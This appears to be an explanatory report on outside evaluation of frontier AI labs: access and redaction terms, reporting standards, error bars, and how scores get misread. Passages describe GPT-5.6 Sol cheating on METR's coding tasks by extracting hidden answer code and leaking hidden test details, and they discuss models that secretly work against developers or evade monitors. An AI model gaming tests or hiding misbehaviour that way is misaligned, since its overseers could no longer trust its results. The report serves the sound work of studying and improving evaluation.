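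Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report and used it extensively. In a notice reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says that it could publish its overall conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR considered most informative. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thinks ideal. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redacted material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration in AI R&D is likely to continue.

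Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR. The safety argument is plausible for details about what causes the speedup. But Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep them secret, and readers can't tell how much each reason contributed. A second evaluator with access to the unredacted report could check METR's reasoning without revealing the details to competitors.

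An earlier arrangement at OpenAI was even less open. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers worked under escort on devices that never left the building. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received the full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

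Readers who know that a passage has been redacted can treat the conclusion with more caution. If the evaluator can't mention the redaction, readers can't tell that the summary is based on incomplete evidence.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations whose staff would carry out embedded assessments, working inside the company with access to internal material. Two of them, METR and Apollo Research, had tested its models before. The other two are Transluce and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

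The terms in the table come mainly from Transluce's announcement and passages by OpenAI and Apollo that thezvi quotes. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details about Apollo, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds some about Transluce and Goodfire.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
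|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what its tests and monitors missed | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring training runs and finding the causes of faults |
| Length | Four months | No length reported | Six weeks, from early December 2026 | No length reported |
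| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, available reasoning, monitoring systems | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts, safety-case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Staff contact | Employees chosen by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | No terms reported | Researchers approved by OpenAI | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
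| Pay | No terms reported | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | No terms reported |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | No terms reported | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information | No terms reported |
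| Publication | Two reports, with limits on what employees said | No terms reported | One report, with no results on internal-only models | Findings as the work progresses |

Apollo's rule about what employees tell it is the most unusual. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a test to meet a deadline. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule stops a misunderstanding or rumour from appearing in a report as fact. But a skipped test may leave no document or log, so the people who were there may be the only source, and OpenAI can keep their account out of the report by declining to attest to it.

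Because Transluce can't publish findings about internal-only models, its report could be accurate but misleading. If it found that OpenAI's alignment tests caught deception in a released model but missed it in an internal one, it could publish only the success. It would send the complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on the failure, but the public wouldn't learn of it from the report.

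Transluce also keeps editorial control and will report which requests for more access OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can appeal against OpenAI's decisions to the company's executives and to the board's committee. Transluce calls the six-week assessment a first step, and the two organisations plan a longer one with broader access in early 2027.

Goodfire's job differs from that of the other three firms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve models. In Scriven's terms this is formative evaluation, and outside expertise may make it very good. But counting it as a fourth independent verdict on OpenAI's safety would be a mistake, and thezvi thinks it looks much like contract work.

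### What Altman promised and what METR asked for

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". He was responding to a similar pledge from Anthropic, in the weeks after the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Transluce says its own access in the pilot is not comparable to employee-like access.

In a proposal published on 14 October, METR asked developers to allow prompt publication and private interviews with staff, and to let evaluators be open about redactions and limits on their access. Mother Jones quotes METR's view that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". METR also wanted to survey misalignment broadly, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its November announcement that the scope it had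 agreed with METR was narrower.

Anthropic came closer to giving evaluators employee-level access. On 15 October it said that six METR staff had company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. METR staff still can't access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

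These terms are much better for readers than those of METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, a study McCandlish describes as separate from the embedded programme. But this account of the terms comes from Anthropic, and METR has not yet shown in a published report how narrow the categories are in practice. Reuters reported in the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks.

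METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information than METR but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on those terms.

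Anthropic compares the programme to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He said that banks get teams of examiners who follow procedures established over decades. He expects six people with employee-level access to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents an employee gets. The comparison is also weak because bank examiners work for public authorities with legal powers, and a bank can't choose its supervisor or end the arrangement when a contract runs out.

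### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Critics mainly object that OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. Interviews matter, she said, because employees tell evaluators what they are missing. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job. He still welcomes the assessments as credible and useful work that OpenAI commissioned voluntarily.

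Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that the company set different terms for each assessor. Different terms are reasonable when the assessors are answering different questions, since Transluce doesn't need the records of a whole training run to judge a set of tests. The more serious problem is that OpenAI makes the final decision on many of those terms, including whether Transluce gets more access if an early finding shows that it needs more.

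OpenAI told NPR that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that it will share what it learns. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors are getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for the safety claims in question.

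The lack of standards explains why the first agreements are cautious and uneven, but not why they offer less than OpenAI's chief executive had promised two months earlier. OpenAI also can't argue that nobody knew how to do more, because Anthropic had already announced broader terms for METR.

### The October dismissals

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees. A spokesperson told CNBC that they had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

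According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. He quotes Balesni recalling that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access the week Balesni left. When Balesni asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public commitment, nobody had a good answer. All three regard the November terms as a retreat from that commitment and argue that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants.

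The company's account and the former employees' account could both be true, since one message can break a confidentiality policy and also tell an evaluator something important. Public information so far doesn't establish what the three shared or whether dismissal was a proportionate response. Whoever was right, the dismissals could make other employees more careful in the interviews that Apollo and Transluce depend on. A written rule about what staff may tell assessors would reduce that problem. Anthropic's rule lets staff share anything outside a few named categories, which is easier to follow than a rule that requires employees to check first whether the company has approved them for the conversation.

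None of the four assessments that OpenAI announced appears to have produced a report by late November 2026. Transluce's six-week assessment will end around mid-January 2027 if it starts on time. Apollo announced four months of work without giving a start date. OpenAI and METR had yet to agree on the scope of a second assessment, which is meant to test OpenAI's monitoring again.

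## What must a published evaluation report contain to be useful?

Most people who rely on an evaluation never see the logs or speak to anyone who ran the test. They have only the report, which can mislead them without containing a false statement if, for example, it omits how many attempts the model had or who paid for the work.

### From model cards to reporting standards

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and her colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model and describe its intended uses and performance, including how well it works for different groups of people. The system cards that developers of large language models now publish are much longer and also cover safeguards and dangerous capabilities. The names overlap, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) calls all such documents "model reports". It finds little consistency in how much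 information they give about each test.

Researchers and governments have since written templates for reporting the evaluation itself. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such template, developed after surveying 25 earlier papers and interviewing ten experts. An audit card has six headings: who the auditors are, what they evaluate, how they do it, what access and resources they have, the integrity of the process (how the auditors got the job and who pays them), and who reviews the work. Auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings. The card also includes "obsolescence criteria", which are changes, such as substantial further training of the model, after which readers should stop relying on the result.

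Canada's principles are more general. *What information should AI evaluators share?* comes from ISED, the government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute. It sets out five minimum disclosures: the intent of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits of the result (including statistical uncertainty), and any conflicts of interest. ISED wants evaluators to be open by default, but accepts that a low-risk system needs less documentation than a dangerous one.

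STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", is narrower and much more detailed. It has 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for a fuller account. For example, the minimum for test length is the number of questions the model answered. If the evaluator used only part of a longer test, full credit also requires stating the original length and how the evaluator picked the questions. All of this has to be in one document, so that readers don't have to search for a benchmark's original paper.

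McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM is for assessing the quality of the report, not of the test. It also has no criterion for who paid the evaluators or whether the developer could edit their report. Both matter when an outsider does the testing.

### Twelve items and the mistakes they prevent

The three templates can be combined into one list. The last column gives a mistake that a reader could easily make without the item.

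| Item | What to report | Mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The decision the test should inform | Treating an engineer's quick check as proof of safety |
| Claim tested | The claim, and which scores would count for or against it | Accepting a pass mark that the evaluator chose after seeing the score |
| Model version | The exact version and the date of the test | Applying the result to a newer model with the same name |
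| Access | Whether safeguards were on, and what logs, time and computing power the evaluator had | Mistaking a refusal for inability |
| Harness | Tools, memory and limits | Crediting the model with an improvement that came from better tools |
| Elicitation effort | The prompts and training the evaluator tried, and for how long | Mistaking a half-hearted attempt for the model's limit |
| Tasks | Their number, source and format, an example, and any overlap with training data | Assuming that small puzzles represent real attacks |
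| Scoring | The grader, the number of attempts, and the treatment of refusals and cheating | Comparing one model's first try with another's best of ten |
| Uncertainty | The interval, the number of runs and any grouping of tasks | Treating luck as a difference in ability |
| Baselines | Scores of named groups of people or earlier models under the same conditions | Finding 65% alarming, or reassuring, for no good reason |
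| Conflicts of interest | Who chose, paid and could overrule the evaluator | Taking a supplier's report for an independent verdict |
| What was not tested | Omitted risks and settings, and when the result expires | Taking silence for a clean bill of health |

The claim takes the most thought, because the evaluator has to decide in advance what the result could prove. McCaslin and colleagues give the imaginary example of a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems, on which science undergraduates score 60%. Picking the right answer is much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level skill, but one that scores higher may or may not have it. If the evaluator had set the 60% threshold only after seeing the model score 58%, readers would have good reason to trust the conclusion less.

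### What three system cards left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a standard that all three researchers also worked on. They chose reports that were unusually detailed for the time, but these still lacked information that could change how a reader understood the results.

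OpenAI's report on its o3 model included a virology test in which the model had to choose one correct answer. Both o3 and its predecessor, o1, scored 59%, which suggests that OpenAI had made no progress. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed which format it used, and it could hardly have flagged the difference because SecureBio published its recommendation only later. But the report would have been more useful if it had warned that the easier format might not distinguish between strong models.

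Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that it had improved, but not whether the improvement mattered. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. (For the virology test, the experts had answered the harder format, which makes Gemini look better than it should.)

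Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example. A reader couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or work out a plan, which would help an attacker in very different ways.

### Is 70% better than 65%?

Suppose a rival of the imaginary security model scores 70% and the original scores 65%. If each developer tested its model on its own random sample of 200 tasks, the standard errors are about 3.2 and 3.4 percentage points, respectively. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for the standard error of the difference between independent scores, √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which is 4.7 points here. The 95% interval for the difference is 5 ± 1.96 × 4.7, or 5 ± 9.2 points.

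The rival could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points worse to 14 points better, so the scores don't show which model is better, or that the two are equally good. With separate samples, each developer would need about 670 tasks for the interval around a 5-point gap to barely exclude zero.

If both models take the same 200 tasks, a task-by-task comparison can narrow this interval, as it did for the engineer's two versions of one model. Miller's formula for this case subtracts 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B under the square root, where r is the correlation between the two models' results. r is usually positive, because models tend to find the same tasks hard. The table applies the formula to three possible patterns of results, all with the models still scoring 65% and 70%.

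| Correlation | Only the rival solves | Only the original solves | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49 tasks | 39 tasks | 5 ± 9.2 points |
| 0.5 | 27 tasks | 17 tasks | 5 ± 6.5 points |
| 0.8 | 14 tasks | 4 tasks | 5 ± 4.1 points |

Only the last pattern supports the claim that the rival is better at such tasks. If the two developers publish only their totals, readers cannot tell which pattern occurred. The developers could each publish a list of anonymous task numbers marked "solved" or "failed" without revealing any questions, though someone would have to make sure that both used the same numbering.

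Repeated attempts at each question can narrow the interval further. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, answering each question twice removes a third of the variance and answering it four times removes half. Repeats can remove at most two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed millions of answers and found that when two models answer the same questions, randomness in their answers usually adds more uncertainty than the choice of questions does, so repeats are often worthwhile.

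An interval can also be too narrow if the tasks are related. If the 200 tasks consist of 40 programs with five similar flaws each, a model may find either all five flaws in a program or none, depending on whether it can analyze that program. The evaluator then has closer to 40 independent observations than 200, and the standard error of the 65% score could be as high as 7.5 points instead of 3.4. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, tripled once he accounted for this kind of grouping.

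Evaluation reports may often understate their uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small. If that is right, a reported margin of error of 5 points should be between about 8 and 12.5 points.

### One model, three time horizons

A decision about scoring can matter more than statistical uncertainty. In a post of 26 June, METR (2026) reported on the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

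GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it included code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests METR would use to grade it.

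| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model might have succeeded honestly if it had tried |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Several informative long tasks have no results left |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | Exploiting a faulty test counts as doing the work |

A reader who saw only the first estimate would place GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer notes, but the last estimate implies that it can handle tasks 24 times as long. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, mostly reflects how little data remained after METR discarded the cheating attempts.

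METR usually counts cheating as failure. This is useful to an employer who wants to know how much work the model will do without cheating. It is less useful to someone worried about dangerous capabilities, because a model that can find hidden source code has shown a real skill, even though it wasn't the skill being tested. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, and adds that the wording of its prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat.

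METR nevertheless concluded that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research and wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Because METR stated its reasons, readers can see that the conclusion depends partly on the developer's evidence.

The post also discloses that METR had access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that this review was only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal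 oversight.

METR says that it tested capability more than alignment, but it found one reason for reassurance about alignment. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI detected this and told METR. METR thinks this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. This is only moderately strong evidence, because clumsy misbehaviour is easier to catch than careful deception. METR recognises this and says it could become more worried if future models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation can't settle this question, which is useful for readers to know before they trust an evaluation that found no problems.

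### How complete are real reports?

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports on the parts of an audit card. Developers and outside evaluators published the reports between October 2023 and February 2025. Each part received 0 if missing, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a comprehensive one. The overall average was 0.86. Average scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and what the evaluators tested (1.25), and lowest for access and resources (0.35) and integrity (0.15).

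Only three of the 20 reports disclosed anything about integrity, and those disclosures mostly concerned the people who supplied human baselines, not the evaluators. None gave obsolescence criteria. Scores varied even within companies. For example, the average scores of four Google DeepMind documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44.

Outside evaluators scored only slightly higher than developers. The published scores average 0.97 for the seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and government institutes, and 0.80 for the 13 by developers. All seven outside reports scored zero on integrity, although the public relies on outsiders largely because it expects them to be independent. METR's note about GPT-5.6 Sol shows that an evaluator can address integrity in only a few paragraphs.

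Some of the low scores reflect the sample, which includes general papers about new models in which testing is only one topic. The three-step scale also hides many differences. But the comparison with STREAM also found large gaps, using much more specific criteria and looking at reports that cover some of the most closely watched risks. STREAM's 28 criteria include alternatives, such as separate ones for human and automated graders, and counting each set of alternatives once leaves 23. Reed and colleagues found that 16 of the 23 were each met at least partly by one or more of the three system cards, but no card met any of the other seven. No report gave an example question, a full description of its elicitation or a result that would have disproved its conclusion.

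The reports also had different weaknesses, so each company could have improved its report by copying what its competitors already did. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no intervals. On each company's best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so low scores mean that readers lacked information, not that the companies broke a rule.

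*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on their general openness, using 100 yes-or-no questions about matters from training data to whistleblower protection. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The index found that companies often publish many test results but too little about their methods for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers of these companies' benchmark scores can't rule out contamination.

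The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, which made headlines, including Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The article rightly advises caution, because in 2025 the researchers replaced many of the questions, made several stricter and added companies such as xAI for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) adds that only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. The researchers had to gather information on six companies themselves, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher.

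Part of the decline is real, however. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. But only about nine of the 100 questions deal directly with evaluations, so a company's total score is weak evidence of how well it documents its test results.

Better reporting takes time, which small evaluators and teams close to a launch often lack. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own criteria and found that a few sentences were often enough. Most of the twelve items are facts the evaluator already knows, such as the model version or the number of attempts. Items that require more testing, particularly human baselines and repeated runs, take the most work. Evaluators who can't run a human baseline can at least state this in the report and compare the model with an earlier one.

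### What evaluators can justifiably withhold

Developers and evaluators have three good reasons to withhold information. First, a complete account of a successful jailbreak is dangerous because it shows readers how to repeat it. Second, a description of an unreleased model could reveal trade secrets that help competitors. METR thinks it reasonable for developers to check reports for trade secrets, partly because developers can then share more with evaluators. Third, evaluators need to keep most test questions private to prevent contamination.

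None of these reasons justifies withholding everything. A question about making a pathogen more dangerous may have to stay secret, but the report can almost always state the number of questions, the confidence interval and who paid for the test. Secrecy is most often justified for the tasks and for details of access, the harness and elicitation.

A redaction can also show readers what kind of material is missing. In an invented example from STREAM, an evaluator shows a question about modifying a pathogen but blacks out the pathogen's name and the desired change. The evaluator notes that four steps of about 600 words are missing from the sample answer and that the question is of about average difficulty. Readers can tell that the test required a long technical procedure rather than a textbook fact, without seeing anything that would help an attacker.

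ISED suggests different versions of a report for different readers. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments get more sensitive material, and the developer gets the detailed findings it needs to fix its system. Under STREAM, a report can omit a sensitive detail without losing points if an independent body, such as a government institute, receives the detail and provides a statement for the report.

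A reviewing body's statement that it received the full report confirms very little. It is much more useful for the body to state that it read the report and found that the omitted evidence supports the published conclusion, provided that it had the time and expertise to check. A regulator with the power to demand the full version would offer more protection than a body that sees only what the developer agrees to share.

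Evaluators should also state in a summary what they left out, though OpenAI's terms have not always allowed this. One sentence can be enough: "We removed two findings that attackers could use, and both make our conclusion less favourable." This reveals no technical detail but keeps readers from assuming that the omitted findings were minor or reassuring.

Publishing a small sample of test questions is a reasonable compromise. Reed and colleagues argue that even one example helps readers considerably while keeping many of the benefits of a private test. ISED warns against releasing much more than that, because developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training. An evaluator with 200 security tasks could publish five of varying difficulty and keep the rest private.

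Some information needs protection only for a while. Publishing a flaw in a chatbot's filters is dangerous when a tester first finds it, but much less so once the developer has fixed it and someone has checked the repair. An evaluator can therefore state in the first report when, or after what event, it will publish the details it withheld.

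## Do published evaluations improve public understanding of AI?

Publishing an evaluation gives people access to some information, but it doesn't guarantee that they understand it, make better decisions with it, or trust the system only as much as the evidence warrants. A reader who sees "AI cracks 65% of security tests" may wrongly conclude that AI can break into 65% of company networks. A hospital manager may understand a score perfectly and still buy the wrong product because the test had little to do with her patients. A report can also be useful by reducing trust, if it leads people to rely less on a weak system. People who feel reassured merely because a report is long have no good reason to trust the system more.

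### How twelve scores became one

The launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 shows how information in a technical report gets lost before it reaches readers. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public.

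ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives twelve scores for the model, at six levels of reasoning effort on two harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

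OpenAI had argued for such features five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to OpenAI, the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model kept having to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With the two settings that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. This is a fair argument for customers who will use those products, but someone comparing models from different companies needs the same conditions for all of them. ARC Prize therefore uses the two harnesses to address separate questions and now reports results from both.

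OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, left out most of this detail. It claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" and listed that figure beside 7.8% for Sol. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had run Astra with its own harness, but didn't mention that Sol's score came from a different one, the standard harness.

Some press coverage then omitted the footnote. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch story compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness. TNW's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reported that Astra had reached "human parity" on the benchmark and that OpenAI's Greg Brockman had declared the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI had taken the parity phrase from a quote by Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who was describing how few actions Astra needed in these games.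 ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", since the games have fixed rules and goals and lack the complexity of the real world.

Buntz (2026) fitted both results into a launch-day headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, so lack of space doesn't explain the omission. TNW's later headline overcorrects, because the harness can't play the games by itself and similar settings had raised Sol only to 38.3% on the public set. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which TNW rightly calls an enormous jump.

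Even a reader who gets the standard score can misjudge it. Astra's 62.7% looks worse than human because ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the environments. But a person can solve a game and still score below 100%, since extra actions lower the score. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. Astra's score comes from a different set of games, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but a typical person would clearly score below 100%.

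### What professionals do with scores

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on how people who work with AI use benchmark results. It is based on interviews with 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against them. Eight worked in research, three in policy, and eight in product development or related roles, including a nurse and a venture capitalist.

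All the respondents used scores to compare models, but few thought a score could show whether a model was good enough. Bad results counted for more than good ones. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project, whereas a high score seldom settled whether to launch a product. A software developer said he had never seen anyone make a critical decision because of a benchmark.

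Researchers were more willing to accept a higher score as progress in itself, and one said a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. People in policy needed to know what a model could do in absolute terms. If one model beats another at biology questions, a policy analyst still doesn't know whether either could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. A senior engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but poor for comparing the health of two people.

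Many interviewees therefore built their own tests or checked models by hand. A doctoral student working on medical AI found that multiple-choice results didn't carry over well to the clinic. Published scores still improved the interviewees' decisions, mainly by helping them rule out models before more expensive testing.

Hardy and colleagues interviewed only 19 people, whom they recruited partly through personal networks and social media. Sixteen were men, which the researchers acknowledge limits how far the findings generalise. The findings rely on people's accounts of their own behaviour, given in September 2024, before much of the current testing of agents existed. The interviewees also knew far more about benchmarks than a typical newspaper reader.

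### What ordinary readers understand

There seems to be little research on whether the public understands evaluation results. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) cites a study in which Bracamonte and colleagues showed non-experts shorter and longer versions of an AI model card. It reports that the card's length was linked both to how well people understood it and to how trustworthy they thought the AI was. Understanding and trust should be measured separately, because a card that increases trust without improving understanding could leave people worse off. *Impact Assessment Card* also describes earlier work in which explanations of terms and flow charts significantly improved comprehension.

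Some designers have borrowed the format of nutrition labels to present AI test results. A simple label could make a score easier to read without making it easier to interpret. Ten grams of sugar is the same amount in any packet, but 70% on one AI test may be a greater achievement than 95% on another.

These studies of cards and labels don't show that readers understand benchmark scores, and counting a system card's downloads wouldn't show it either. Researchers could easily test this directly by showing half of a group Astra's 99.9% alone and the other half both scores with a sentence about the harness, then asking everyone what the model can do and how sure they are. Without experiments like this, nobody can safely claim that publishing scores has made the public better informed.

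### How people misread METR's chart

METR's chart of time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, has reached a much larger audience than most evaluations. The Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?* calls the chart an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the highest figure.

METR has tried hard to prevent misunderstandings. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with the chart, answers common questions about it. In January, METR (2026) also published a list of limitations by one of the original paper's main authors. The table applies these explanations to a model with a 12-hour horizon.

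| Misreading | METR's explanation |
|---|---|
| It can work alone for 12 hours | The hours measure how long a person needs; models are usually several times faster |
| It can do any mental work that takes a person 12 hours | The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity; horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter |
| A company can hand over any software task shorter than that | Some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more |
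| It can replace an experienced employee for 12 hours | The human times are for people new to the project, such as a freelancer |
| The figure is precise | METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours |

These explanations haven't stopped the misreadings. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, complained that social media posts had applied a result about software to tasks in general. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* found that many people read the original paper as a prediction that AI could automate much of the economy within five years. Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx, then on METR's technical staff, as saying that people were "reading too much into the graph". The correct information was on the same page as the chart, but people share the chart by itself.

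The picture also makes individual results look more certain than they are. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader two months earlier. Its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, so it included the previous leader's estimate of about 6 hours. Visitors to METR's page had to hover over the dot to see this. (The comparison is somewhat more certain than this suggests, because METR gives models the same tasks.)

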